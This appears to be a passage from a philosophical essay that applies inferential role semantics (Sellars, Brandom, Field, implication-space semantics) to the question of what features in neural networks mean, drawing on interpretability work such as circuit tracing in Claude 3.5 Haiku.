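Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor held, roughly, that a state means whatever reliably causes it under suitable conditions. Sellars's circularity argument does not affect their theories, because the learner in them obeys no rule. Brandom (2018) challenges this kind of theory directly in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*.

For Brandom, a classification becomes a description when it has consequences, whether for action or for further classification. Suppose someone has a wand that lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". By pointing it at enough things, they learn that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs are not. They can now apply the word without mistakes, but they have no idea what it means to call something grivey, because nothing follows from it. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are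 just as uninformative until someone explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means decide later.

A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things is in the same position as the owner of the wand. It may be as reliable as any human observer, but a person who reports that something is red can also conclude that it is coloured and rule out that it is wholly green. The parrot can do neither, so according to Brandom it has labelled the thing without describing it.

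We can conclude from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, but Brandom points out that we would conclude the same from a photocell tuned to red light. In both cases we rely on a correlation with red things, and the inference is ours. If John tells us that the traffic light is red, we can rely on a correlation too, but we can also take what he said as a premise and conclude that the traffic has to stop. Similarly, a researcher who uses a feature as a detector infers that the text is French when the feature is active. The researcher's inference is no evidence that anything follows from the feature's activation within the network.

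Brandom takes the general principle from Michael Dummett, who held that the content of an expression has two parts: the circumstances in which it is proper to apply it, and the proper consequences of applying it. Two sentences can match in one part but not the other. "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are proper to assert in the same circumstances. But only the first implies that lightning will not kill the speaker in the next minute, because the second is only about what the speaker now expects. A theory based on circumstances alone would give both sentences the same meaning. It would also give the same meaning to two features that were active on exactly the same passages but had different effects in later layers.

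### Brandom's four levels

"How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science", the lecture with the parrot example, divides concept use into four levels, each of which requires the ones before it.

| Level | What the concept user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Respond reliably to one kind of thing | The parrot's "That's red" |
| Describing | Treat one classification as a reason for or against another | "It's a raspberry and it's red, so it's ripe" |
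| Forming compounds | Use a description inside a conditional or a negation without asserting it | "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" |
| Analysing compounds | Find new concepts in the patterns that sentences share | "admires himself" |

If we know only what triggers a feature, we have reason to treat it as a label but not as a description, though it may do more than label. Brandom adds that learning a label, or building it from simpler labels, does not make it a description. For example, a feature that the network learned in training and that is active only on French legal writing is still just a compound label unless something follows from it.

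Evidence that a feature has effects is also not enough to show that it describes something. As Brandom notes, a piece of iron classifies its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Rust has effects too, since it weakens the iron, but it is not a description. Brandom requires that one classification be a *reason* for another. Steering a model with a French feature makes it write French, but this shows only that the feature has effects in the sense that rust does.

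The third level depends on a distinction between the content of a claim and the act of making it. From John's report that the traffic light is red, we can infer that traffic should stop, and also that John has a clear view of the light. We can test which of these belongs to the content by putting the sentence into a conditional, where nobody asserts it. "If the traffic light is red, traffic should stop" still holds, but "If the traffic light is red, John has a clear view of it" does not, so the second consequence came from John's act of reporting.

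A similar test might work on a network, although Brandom does not propose one. The test would give the model an English sentence that begins "If the letter is in French" and examine the effect of the French feature. If the feature's activation makes further conclusions about the letter more likely while the model keeps writing in English, that would be some evidence that the network separates the content *French* from acting on it. If it just switches the output to French, the network may have only a trigger and a response.

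The fourth level comes from Gottlob Frege's logic. "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau" both imply that someone admired himself, while "Kant admired Rousseau" does not. The first two sentences share a pattern, in which the same name fills both places, but they share no word that is missing from the third. We find this pattern by taking sentences apart, substituting one name for another throughout.

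Brandom doubts that connectionist systems, an older name for neural networks like these, could do this in the standard way, because they have no explicit symbols to substitute. His doubt is reasonable but not decisive, since subtracting one direction from an activation vector and adding another is a kind of substitution. But a plain sum of directions for Kant, Rousseau and admiring is the same whichever man does the admiring, so a network would also need a way to mark who admires whom. Today's language models handle such sentences easily in their output, which suggests that they have one, but a list of features and their triggers isn't enough to find it.

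Brandom's levels rank whole creatures and machines by what they can do, not the states inside them. Strictly speaking, a feature doesn't describe a passage any more than a brain cell does. A more cautious claim would be that the feature is part of what enables the whole system to describe the passage.

### Keeping score

What makes one claim a reason for another? Brandom's answer is that claiming is a social act that changes what others may hold a speaker to. Someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles them to it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game in which everyone keeps a score for everyone else, consisting of the claims each player is committed to, with a mark against those the player is entitled to. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets out the three relations that determine how the score changes:

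- Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one prevents a player from being entitled to the other.
- An inference preserves commitment if anyone committed to the premises counts as committed to the conclusion.
- An inference preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to the premises counts as entitled to the conclusion, unless something else defeats it.

Suppose Tom says that boysenberries are red. Jill records this as one of his commitments and adds that they are coloured, because she thinks that anyone committed to the first claim is also committed to the second. She also considers being red good evidence that they are edible, so if she counts Tom as entitled to claim that they are red, she counts him as entitled to claim that they are edible. Now suppose he had already said that boysenberries are blue. Jill holds that the two colours are incompatible, so she keeps both claims on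 her list of his commitments but counts him as entitled to neither. For Jill, the inferential role of "boysenberries are red" is everything that determines how she updates speakers' scores (their commitments and entitlements) in this way. A later theory, implication-space semantics, gives such roles a mathematical form.

Brandom also calls himself a pragmatist about meaning, holding that the only point of assigning meanings is to explain how people properly use their words. MacFarlane finds that this pragmatism, in its basic form, does not support inferentialism. Davidson was a pragmatist in the same sense, but he explained meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true. For him, the concept of truth gets its significance from its place in a larger theory used to make sense of people as rational.

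Brandom prefers inference because inferring is something people do, so it connects meaning directly with practice. MacFarlane replies that asserting is also something people do, and that truth can be a standard for asserting just as validity can be a standard for inferring. He adds that players in the scorekeeping game do not even keep track of inferring. If someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, Tom can defend it by saying that the apple is a red Winesap. Jill may then count him as entitled to the claim, even if he never inferred ripeness from redness and sees no connection between them.

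A stronger kind of pragmatism would define meaning entirely in terms of what people may or must do, and this might favour Brandom. But then a commitment to the claim that frogs are amphibians has to be a commitment to *do* something, and MacFarlane cannot identify what that would be. It cannot be a commitment to assert everything that follows from the claim, because infinitely many things do. It might be a commitment to defend one's entitlement to the claim when challenged, but this explains the commitment by mentioning it again. MacFarlane suggests that commitments are more like strikes in baseball, which affect what players must do but are not themselves duties. The scorekeepers could write sentences in red and yellow columns without ever using the word "commitment".

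Scorekeeping is something people do, so Brandom could still start there and explain what it is to treat someone as committed. MacFarlane leaves open whether this explanation can avoid circularity. If it cannot, he concludes, a pragmatist has no compelling reason to give up truth conditions. Similarly, someone could agree that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it and still deny that the relevant use is inference.

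### Norms and causes

Sellars and Brandom explain inferential roles by what people ought to do or may do. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed a causal version instead, in which a role is a pattern of transitions in a mind. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two versions respond to the same worry. Inference seems to be a relation between things that already have meaning, so a theory that explains meaning by inference needs to explain inference in other terms. Normative theories appeal to correctness. Causal theories appeal either to the transitions that a person regularly makes or to those that the person is disposed to make in actual and possible circumstances. (Block's theory also has a second factor, which connects thoughts with the world.)

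Causal and normative versions of inferential role semantics differ in how they account for mistakes in reasoning. If a gambler always infers from five heads in a row that tails is due, then on a simple causal theory that inference is part of what the gambler means by "tails", whereas on a normative theory the gambler means what everyone else means but reasons badly. A causal theorist can try to exclude the mistake, perhaps by counting only the inferences the gambler would make after calm reflection, but then has to explain, without appealing to correctness, why only those inferences count.

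Sellars is harder to classify than Brandom because his account sounds partly causal but also depends on norms. He says that the pattern in a beginner's speech can give that speech meaning before the beginner grasps any rule. The account still depends on norms because the pattern was produced by trainers who do grasp the rules.

For a feature in a network, the two versions would require different things:

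| Part of the role | Causal version | Normative version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Which inputs activate the feature, or would activate it | Which inputs make it correct for the feature to be active |
| Internal | Which other features it activates or suppresses, alone and in combination | Which other features ought to be active, or ought not to be, when it is |
| Exit | Which outputs it makes more or less likely | Which outputs it makes correct or incorrect |

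Recordings and interventions can in principle reveal a feature's whole causal role. Suppose they show that a feature for French text regularly activates a feature for authors who live in France. On the causal version, this link is part of the first feature's role, even though many people who write in French live elsewhere. On the normative version, the link could be an error, but only if the network has failed to meet some standard. Training supplies a standard for predicting the next token but none directly for the steps between features, and whether networks are subject to norms at all is disputed.

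A further obstacle for Brandom is that inferential roles belong first to sentences, because only a sentence can be a premise or a conclusion, and words have meaning through what they contribute to sentences. An active French feature might be comparable to the sentence *this passage is in French* or only to the word "French", but either way it makes no claim that anyone could challenge. If a language model takes part in the game at all, the model is the player and the sentences it outputs are its moves. Since Jill could credit Tom with an entitlement without knowing how he reached his conclusion, scorekeepers could settle what the model's sentences mean without looking inside it. Two models could then have the same scores and very different features. The features would explain how each model produces its sentences but would not determine what the sentences mean.

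## Exact definitions of an inferential role

Sellars and Brandom explain what goes into an inferential role, but comparing two features also requires a test for when two roles are the same. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, considers this the crucial question for any theory that explains meaning by role. Some differences clearly should not count. Two people who both infer from rain that the streets will be wet don't mean different things by "rain" just because one takes longer to infer it.

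Two definitions are exact enough to try on features. Hartry Field published one in 1977 that uses probabilities. The other, implication-space semantics, uses sets of good implications, and Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom set it out in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). Both definitions are for sentences, so to apply them to a network we have to treat an active feature as an accepted sentence, such as "this passage is in French".

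### Field's probabilities

Under Field's definition, as Block reports it, two sentences A and B have the same role if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C, where the conditional probability P(A | C) is how confident a thinker would be in A on learning C. For example, "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is an unmarried man" have the same role for Jill if nothing she could learn would make her more confident of one than of the other.

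The simplest substitute for confidence in a network is frequency. P(A | C) then becomes the share of passages activating feature C that also activate feature A. Suppose researchers record four features on eight passages, writing 1 for active and 0 for inactive:

| Passage | Wine | French | Food | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
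| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wine and food are each active on four passages, but they have different roles. Of the three passages that activate law, one activates wine and none activates food, so P(wine | law) = 1/3 and P(food | law) = 0. Wine and French both have a probability of 1/3 given law and 1/2 given food. Their columns are identical, so no other choice of C could separate them, even a complicated one such as "food or law, but not both". Under the definition, they have the same role, even though being about wine is different from being in French.

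This limit is quite general. If C can be A itself, then P(A | A) = 1, so B has the same role as A only if P(B | A) = 1. Likewise, P(A | B) must be 1. On recorded activations, therefore, two features have the same role exactly when they are always active together. If C has to be a sentence other than A and B, the test is weaker and can assign the same role to features that are never active together. A bee feature and a wasp feature would pass if the two were equally likely given every other sentence. This is one case of a wider problem with symmetrical roles.

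Field's definition is less limited than the frequency table because Jill can have a view about cases she has never met. She may think an English passage about wine is possible, and given one, she would be confident that it was about wine but not that it was in French. The table has no such passage, so the corresponding probability would be zero divided by zero. Researchers could supply the missing case by intervening to activate one feature without the other. They also have to choose how strongly a feature must respond to count as active, and a different cutoff could change which features share a role.

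Another objection to Field's definition, from Gilbert Harman, is that it leaves no room for people to change their minds, since a thinker who follows the rules of probability only moves from, for example, 0.67 confidence in a claim to 0.52. Block replies that, on Field's view, that movement is changing one's mind. He thinks the real gap is that a thinker can update probabilities only for hypotheses already under consideration, while reasoning includes thinking of new ones. A table of a network's activations has a similar gap, since it covers only the features that researchers have already found. If the network also uses a feature they have missed, two roles might look the same only because the table omits the feature that would distinguish them.

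### Implication-space semantics

Brandom's *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* starts with a set of sentences. A candidate implication is any pair of sets of those sentences, one of premises and one of conclusions. Some candidates are good implications and the rest are bad. Brandom calls the set of sentences together with the good implications a vocabulary.

Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) counts an implication with several conclusions as good if it would be incoherent to accept all of the premises and reject all of the conclusions. An implication with no conclusions is good if its premises are incompatible with one another. A single list of good implications can therefore record what a sentence follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out.

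The theory then needs three more definitions:

- **Range of subjunctive robustness.** This consists of every addition that would make an implication good or keep it good. An addition is a pair ⟨X, Y⟩, where X joins the premises and Y joins the conclusions. The range of ⟨Γ, Δ⟩ is {⟨X, Y⟩ : ⟨Γ ∪ X, Δ ∪ Y⟩ is good}, where ∪ means putting two sets together.
- **Role.** The role of an implication is the class of all candidates that have the same range.
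- **Content.** The content of a sentence A is a pair of roles. Its premise role is the role of ⟨{A}, ∅⟩, and its conclusion role is the role of ⟨∅, {A}⟩, where ∅ is the empty set.

Topos Institute uses "role" for the range itself, but this makes no difference to which sentences have the same role.

Brandom illustrates the need for ranges with Tweety, who is a bird. From "Tweety is a bird" we may infer "Tweety flies", but not if we add that Tweety is a penguin. With the three sentences *bird*, *penguin* and *flies*, there are 8 possible sets of premises and 8 possible sets of conclusions, which gives 64 candidates. Of these, 37 have a sentence on both sides. They are good automatically, because no one can coherently accept and reject the same sentence, a requirement called containment. We can ignore the candidate with nothing on either side, which leaves 26 to settle. If we suppose that flying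 is incompatible with being a penguin, it is natural to count seven of them as good:

| Premises | Conclusions | Why it is good |
|---|---|---|
| bird | flies | Birds normally fly |
| bird | penguin, flies | A bird that isn't a penguin normally flies |
| penguin | bird | Penguins are birds |
| penguin | bird, flies | Rejecting *bird* is already incoherent |
| penguin, flies | none | Penguins don't fly |
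| penguin, flies | bird | The premises are already incompatible |
| bird, penguin, flies | none | The premises are already incompatible |

There are 64 possible additions to the inference from *bird* to *flies*. The inference fails only when the result has exactly *bird* and *penguin* as premises and only *flies* as a conclusion. Four additions produce that result, because adding a sentence that is already there changes nothing, so the range contains the other 60. The inference from *penguin* to *bird* remains good under all 64. A list of good inferences would include both without showing that only the first can be defeated by an addition.

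For the premise role of *bird*, we start with *bird* as the only premise and no conclusion, and find which additions produce a good implication. Doing the same for *penguin* shows where their roles differ:

| Addition | Starting from *bird* | Starting from *penguin* |
|---|---|---|
| *flies* as a conclusion | Good | Bad |
| *bird* as a conclusion | Good | Good |
| *flies* as a premise | Bad, because birds can fly | Good, because the premises are incompatible |
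| *penguin* as a premise and *flies* as a conclusion | Bad | Bad |

The conclusion roles differ as well. *Bird* follows from *penguin*, but *penguin* doesn't follow from *bird*. *Flies* has a different conclusion role from either, since it follows from *bird* alone but not from *bird* and *penguin* together.

Some candidates that look different share a role. The premise *penguin* alone has the same range as the premises *bird* and *penguin* together, namely 56 of the 64 additions. Once we have supposed that Tweety is a penguin, also supposing that Tweety is a bird adds nothing, so we can replace either set of premises with the other in any good implication without making it bad. For Brandom, having the same role means being interchangeable in this way.

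The definition does not specify which implications are good. If researchers counted an implication between features as good whenever its conclusion usually accompanies its premises, wine and French in the earlier table would again have the same role. Using the results of interventions instead could give them different roles.

### Defeated inferences and broken chains

The inference from *bird* to *flies* violates two properties that logicians usually assume. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding premises never makes a good inference bad. Adding the premise *penguin* defeats this one. The second is transitivity, which allows us to chain inferences together. *Penguin* implies *bird* and *bird* implies *flies*, but *penguin* does not imply *flies*. Brandom points out that further premises can often defeat reasons in law and medicine in the same way.

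Topos Institute considers whether the inference from "it's a cat" to "it has four legs" is missing a premise, as a traditional logician could reply. If the premise is "all cats have four legs", a cat that loses a leg stops being a cat. A more careful premise would have to exclude accidents, birth defects, extra legs caused by radiation and so on, and there is no reason to think the list would ever be complete. If an inference needed a complete list to be good, hardly any ordinary inference would be good.

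One might hope to give up monotonicity and keep a weaker form of transitivity. This form says that if some premises imply A, and the same premises together with A imply B, then the premises imply B. Tweety's case doesn't break this rule directly, since *penguin* and *bird* together do not imply *flies*. But the rule causes trouble once the vocabulary contains "if". For Brandom, the purpose of "if" is to let people state that an implication is good, so "if A then B" should follow from some premises exactly when adding A to them would imply B. The trouble then arises as follows:

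1. *Bird*, *flies* and *penguin* together imply *flies*, by containment.
2. So *bird* and *flies* together imply "if *penguin* then *flies*", by the rule for "if".
3. *Bird* implies *flies*.
4. So *bird* alone implies "if *penguin* then *flies*", by the weaker form of transitivity.
5. So *bird* and *penguin* together imply *flies*, by the rule for "if" again.

The last step is the inference we wanted to block. So someone who wants defeasible inferences, containment and an "if" that works this way has to give up even the weaker form of transitivity.

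A content has both a premise role and a conclusion role because two sentences can share one and differ in the other. Suppose A and B have the same conclusion role. By containment, A implies A, so A must also imply B, and B must imply A in the same way. If inferences could always be chained together and never defeated, whatever followed from A would also follow from B, and vice versa, so their premise roles would match too. Without those assumptions, the premise roles can differ, as they do for Brandom's two sentences about writing a book on Hegel.

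The theory suits learned associations well, although neither Hlobil nor Brandom developed it for neural networks. Suppose researchers call an implication between features good when the conclusion is active in at least 75% of the cases where the premises are. Feature B might accompany A 80% of the time, and C might accompany A and B together 80% of the time. If C never occurs without B, then C accompanies A only 64% of the time, so the implication from A to C is not good even though the other two are. Associations also have exceptions. For example, most passages about birds mention flight, but most passages about penguins do not. A theory that required monotonicity or transitivity would force researchers to call such patterns mistakes or ignore them.

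Apart from requiring containment, the theory allows any pattern of good and bad implications. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about whether a network's features reason by finding that they fit the formalism. They can use the formalism to record a role exactly, but they need other evidence that the role is inferential.

### Do roles combine?

People can understand new sentences, apparently because they know the words and how to combine them. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts. Block describes an objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore that meanings are compositional but inferential roles are not, so meanings cannot be inferential roles. For example, someone who thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", but may not infer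 it from "this is rattling" or from "this is a snake". The role of the whole then seems to include something that the roles of the parts do not supply.

An inferentialist could reply that the danger of rattling snakes is a fact about snakes and has nothing to do with what "rattling snake" means. This removes the problem inference, but the inferentialist then needs a principled way to decide which inferences belong to meaning. Finding one is also the main difficulty in avoiding holism.

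Block offers a different reply to those who want to include every inference. He suggests that the meaning of a word could be an ordered pair of the inferences to sentences containing the word and the inferences from those sentences. The role of "rattling" then includes its use with other words, such as "snake", so the rattling-snake inference already belongs to the roles of both words.

Implication-space semantics makes this reply precise, at least for whole sentences. Suppose *dangerous* follows from *rattling* and *snake* together but from neither alone. The range of the premise *rattling* then already contains the addition of *snake* as a premise and *dangerous* as a conclusion. Brandom finds the premise role of "*rattling* and *snake*" by adjunction, an operation that puts the premises of the two premise roles together and takes the role of the result. The combined range contains the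 addition of *dangerous* as a conclusion, as it should.

The role of an adjunction depends only on the roles of its parts. Suppose *clattering* has the same premise role as *rattling*. An addition makes *clattering* and *snake* a good implication exactly when that addition, combined with *snake*, is in the range of *clattering*. *Rattling* has the same range, so the same additions work for *rattling* and *snake*, and the two adjunctions have the same role.

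The other logical words have fixed rules too. "Not" swaps the premise role and the conclusion role. The conclusion role of "if *bird* then *flies*" is the adjunction of *bird* as a premise with *flies* as a conclusion, so its range is the same 60 additions we found for the inference itself. "Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird" therefore follows without any premises but stops following if we add *penguin*. For "A and B" to follow, A must follow, B must follow, and the implication with both A and B as alternative conclusions must be good. Ordinary logic needs only the first two conditions, because monotonicity then guarantees the third.

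So roles defined in this way do combine by fixed operations, contrary to Fodor and Lepore's claim that they can't. But this is a limited success, because computing the adjunction of two roles requires knowing which implications are good throughout the vocabulary. This is why Topos Institute calls the theory "both a compositional and a holistic semantics". In our example, the role of *snake* already included what happens when *rattling* is added, so someone who had never considered the two together could not use that role to work out that rattling snakes are dangerous.

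How much this matters depends on what compositionality is meant to explain. Block argues that a theory of what meaning consists in need not explain how people work out new sentences, which is a question for psychology. If he is right, the reply is enough. But Fodor and Lepore want compositionality because it would explain how people understand new thoughts, and the reply still leaves unexplained how people understand the parts. The reply also covers only sentences joined by words such as "and" and "if", not the way words combine inside a sentence. For example, "This is a fake gun" does not mean that the thing is fake and is a gun.

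### Adding vectors before a nonlinear step

A neural network separates these two demands when it combines features. If each feature is a direction, the activation vector for two features together is their sum, like the French statute's vector (3, 3, 1, 1). The sum depends only on the parts, and the network can form it for a combination that never occurred in training. But the next layer usually applies a nonlinear step. In a common version, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

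Suppose a unit for *dangerous* adds the strengths of *rattling* and *snake* and subtracts 1.5, while a unit for *flies* takes the strength of *bird* and subtracts twice the strength of *penguin*. With each active feature at strength 1, their outputs would be:

| Active features | Unit | Before the nonlinear step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| rattling | dangerous | −0.5 | 0 |
| snake | dangerous | −0.5 | 0 |
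| rattling and snake | dangerous | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bird | flies | 1 | 1 |
| bird and penguin | flies | −1 | 0 |

*Rattling* and *snake* together have an effect that neither has alone, and *penguin* defeats the effect of *bird*. If *penguin* also activates *bird* in an earlier layer, the chain from *penguin* to *flies* breaks, just as it did for Tweety. Adding up the outputs for single features would not reveal any of these effects. But the vectors of the parts, together with the network's weights, determine the result, even for a new combination.

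Fodor and Lepore could take this as support, because how the vectors compose explains how the network handles new cases, while the roles are only a record of what it does with them. But a vector is a vehicle for meaning, and a rule for building complex vehicles from simple ones doesn't tell us what any of them means. An inferentialist can accept that vectors and weights explain why a network has the roles it has, and still hold that the roles are the meanings. However, the inferentialist can't claim that the roles explain how the network handles new combinations.

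### How large a full role is

Each sentence in a vocabulary can appear among the premises, among the conclusions, on both sides or on neither, so *n* sentences give 4ⁿ candidate implications. Excluding the empty implication and those that containment settles leaves 3ⁿ − 1.

| Sentences | Candidate implications | Left to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,048 |
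| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16,384 | a number with 9,865 digits | a number with 7,818 digits |

The last row is for one of the sparse autoencoders Chou and colleagues used. Field's definition has a similar problem. Block cites Harman's calculation that a thinker with only thirty pieces of evidence would need a billion conditional probabilities, roughly the number of ways thirty sentences can each be true or false.

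No one will measure the full role of a feature in a real model, so researchers have to choose a part of it. With 16,384 features, there are about 268 million implications with one premise and one conclusion, which is perhaps manageable. But testing only these would show that *bird* implies *flies* and miss that *penguin* defeats the inference. With two premises and one conclusion, there are already about 2.2 trillion. Sparse activity reduces the number to test, since most large combinations of features hardly ever occur, but a role also includes what would follow in cases that never occur.

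Because roles are so large, it is also easier to show that two roles differ than that they are the same. One addition that works for one feature and fails for another shows that their roles differ. To show that two roles are the same, a researcher would have to check every addition or have a general reason to expect no exceptions. The weights could provide such a reason, because they determine all of a network's responses. They are a far shorter description than the full list, but it is hard to read roles from them directly.

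*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a partial list. It describes a working system that uses the formalism to build a knowledge base from a conversation between a human expert and a language model. The expert asserts or denies claims, and the model flags combinations that may be incoherent. If the expert resolves a conflict by withdrawing or refining a claim, the program records a good implication. If the expert rejects the objection, the program records nothing, so a mistaken objection only wastes a turn.

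Allen tried the system on part of PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data came from, with an editor of the standard's specifications as the expert. The model generated seven challenges about a 350-word passage, six of which matched design problems the standard's developers had documented. The session ended with 19 claims and nine accepted implications. Allen notes that the session tested whether the system could organise what the expert already knew, not whether it could discover anything new.

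Allen then used an automated reasoner to confirm that the resulting vocabulary was neither monotonic nor transitive, and linked these properties to the designers' decisions. But the program counts an implication as good only if the expert accepted it or containment requires it. With 19 claims, there are over a billion candidates that containment doesn't require, and the program treats all but nine of them as bad. In one case, a claim about delegation implies each of two claims about responsibility, but adding either of the two as a premise defeats the inference to the other. The two claims are compatible, and the inference fails only because no one entered the version with the extra premise. Much of the structure the reasoner found may therefore reflect questions that no one asked. A researcher who records a feature's role needs to mark untested implications separately from bad ones, or gaps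 in the experiment will look like exceptions in the network.

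## Reading a feature's role from a trained network

To list the good implications among a network's features, researchers need a test for when one feature *licenses* another, meaning that the second follows from the first. Experiments on trained networks suggest at least three tests, and a pair of features can pass one test and fail another.

### Three measures of licensing

Suppose *f* is a feature for French text and *g* is a feature for France.

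- **Association.** *g* is more likely to be active when *f* is active, so P(*g* | *f*) is higher than P(*g*). Recordings of the network on ordinary text are enough to check this.
- **Intervention.** Raising or suppressing *f* changes the value of *g* on the same passage.
- **Output.** Raising *f* makes the network more likely to write things that follow from what *f* supposedly means. If *f* means *French text*, these might include "The author probably knows French."

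The output measure needs someone to say beforehand what follows from *French text*. It can therefore check a proposed meaning but not discover one.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe features for which the measures give conflicting results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, they often found late-layer features that are active just before a certain word but make that word less likely. One of them is active when the model is about to write "Austin". By association, "Austin" follows from this feature, since the word usually comes next, but by intervention the feature counts against "Austin". If a researcher labelled the feature "Austin comes next" from its top passages, the label would also fail the output measure. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they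 are unsure of the exact role.

Sellars's point about the piece of chalk favours intervention over association, though whether any causal step is an inference is a separate question.

### Unit tests for concepts

An earlier experiment shows how much the results of association and intervention can differ. In software engineering, a unit test checks that one part of a program does what its specification requires. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) defines four such tests for concepts. Its specification comes from Jerry Fodor, who opposed inferential role semantics, but a causal theory of roles shares his requirement that concepts act as mental causes and effects.

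They generated images that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations was a class with an invented name, such as "dax" or "blick", and 1,000 training images. They tested five image networks, three of them already trained on other pictures. They then applied linear classifiers to each network's final activation vector to identify the class and to detect single properties such as *horizontal*.

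| Test | What a network has to do |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label correctly when one property of the image changes and everything else stays the same |
| Reuse | Represent *horizontal* so that one detector finds it in every class that has it |
| Modularity | Keep the other properties detectable after the experimenters delete *horizontal* |
| Causality | Fall to chance, 1 in 18, when they delete a property that belongs to the class, and otherwise do as well as before |

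The networks did well on the first three tests but not on the causality test. A detector could find *horizontal* in the activation vector, but deleting what it found did not affect the labels in the way the theory requires. So a detector can read a property from a vector even when the label doesn't depend on the part it reads.

Limitations of the tools may partly explain the gap. The deletion method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, and the main results come from removing only the most prominent direction, so the networks may have relied on the information that remained. Lovering and Pavlick expected that better tools for analysing internal states might close the gap.

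### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing, a more recent tool, follows effects from feature to feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream, and two kinds of layer read from it and add to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each token's vector separately. Single units in the MLP layers tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the method replaces them with features:

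1. **Train the features.** A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from itself. A *cross-layer transcoder* instead learns to predict what each MLP layer will output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. If **x** is the residual stream at a layer, the features there have the activations **a** = JumpReLU(*W***x**), where *W* is a learned matrix and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. Training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features at once.
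2. **Build a replacement model.** The features take the place of the MLP units, while the attention layers stay as they were.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The features' predictions are never perfect, so the researchers add the missing part at each layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values from the original model. (They do the same with the numbers that rescale the vectors.) The corrected model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
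4. **Draw the attribution graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible output tokens. An edge's strength is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight connecting the source to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. **Prune and group.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm removes nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.
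6. **Test the graph.** They change the features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5 and two inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texas* | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| *say a capital* | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The total is 2.8, so the feature is active. Without *Texas* the total would be 1.0, and without *say a capital* it would be 1.8, so the feature would be inactive in either case. The conclusion therefore needs both premises, as *dangerous* needed both *rattling* and *snake*, even though the edges look like two separate contributions. The graph shows what each input added for a single prompt. Finding out what would have happened without one of them takes a further calculation or an experiment.

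### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised it from a similar sentence.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin" features, which make the token "Austin" more likely. In the shorter route, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly.

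To test the longer route, the researchers inhibited each group in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

| Inhibited group | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Dallas* | *Texas* and *say Austin* weaken; *say a capital* hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| *capital* | *say a capital* and *say Austin* weaken; *Texas* hardly changes | |
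| *say a capital* | | Words that are not capitals |

*Texas* and *say a capital* are both active on this prompt, but neither depends much on the other. Someone who recorded only which features were active couldn't distinguish this pair from *Dallas* and *Texas*, where one feature leads to the other.

The researchers then found the features for California by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the answer normally depends on an intermediate representation of a state, and that *California* can take the place of *Texas* in the same process. Brandom doubted that neural networks could substitute one term for another within a pattern. Here the experimenters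 made the substitution, but the rest of the network processed the California features as it would have processed the Texas ones. Similar swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the process.

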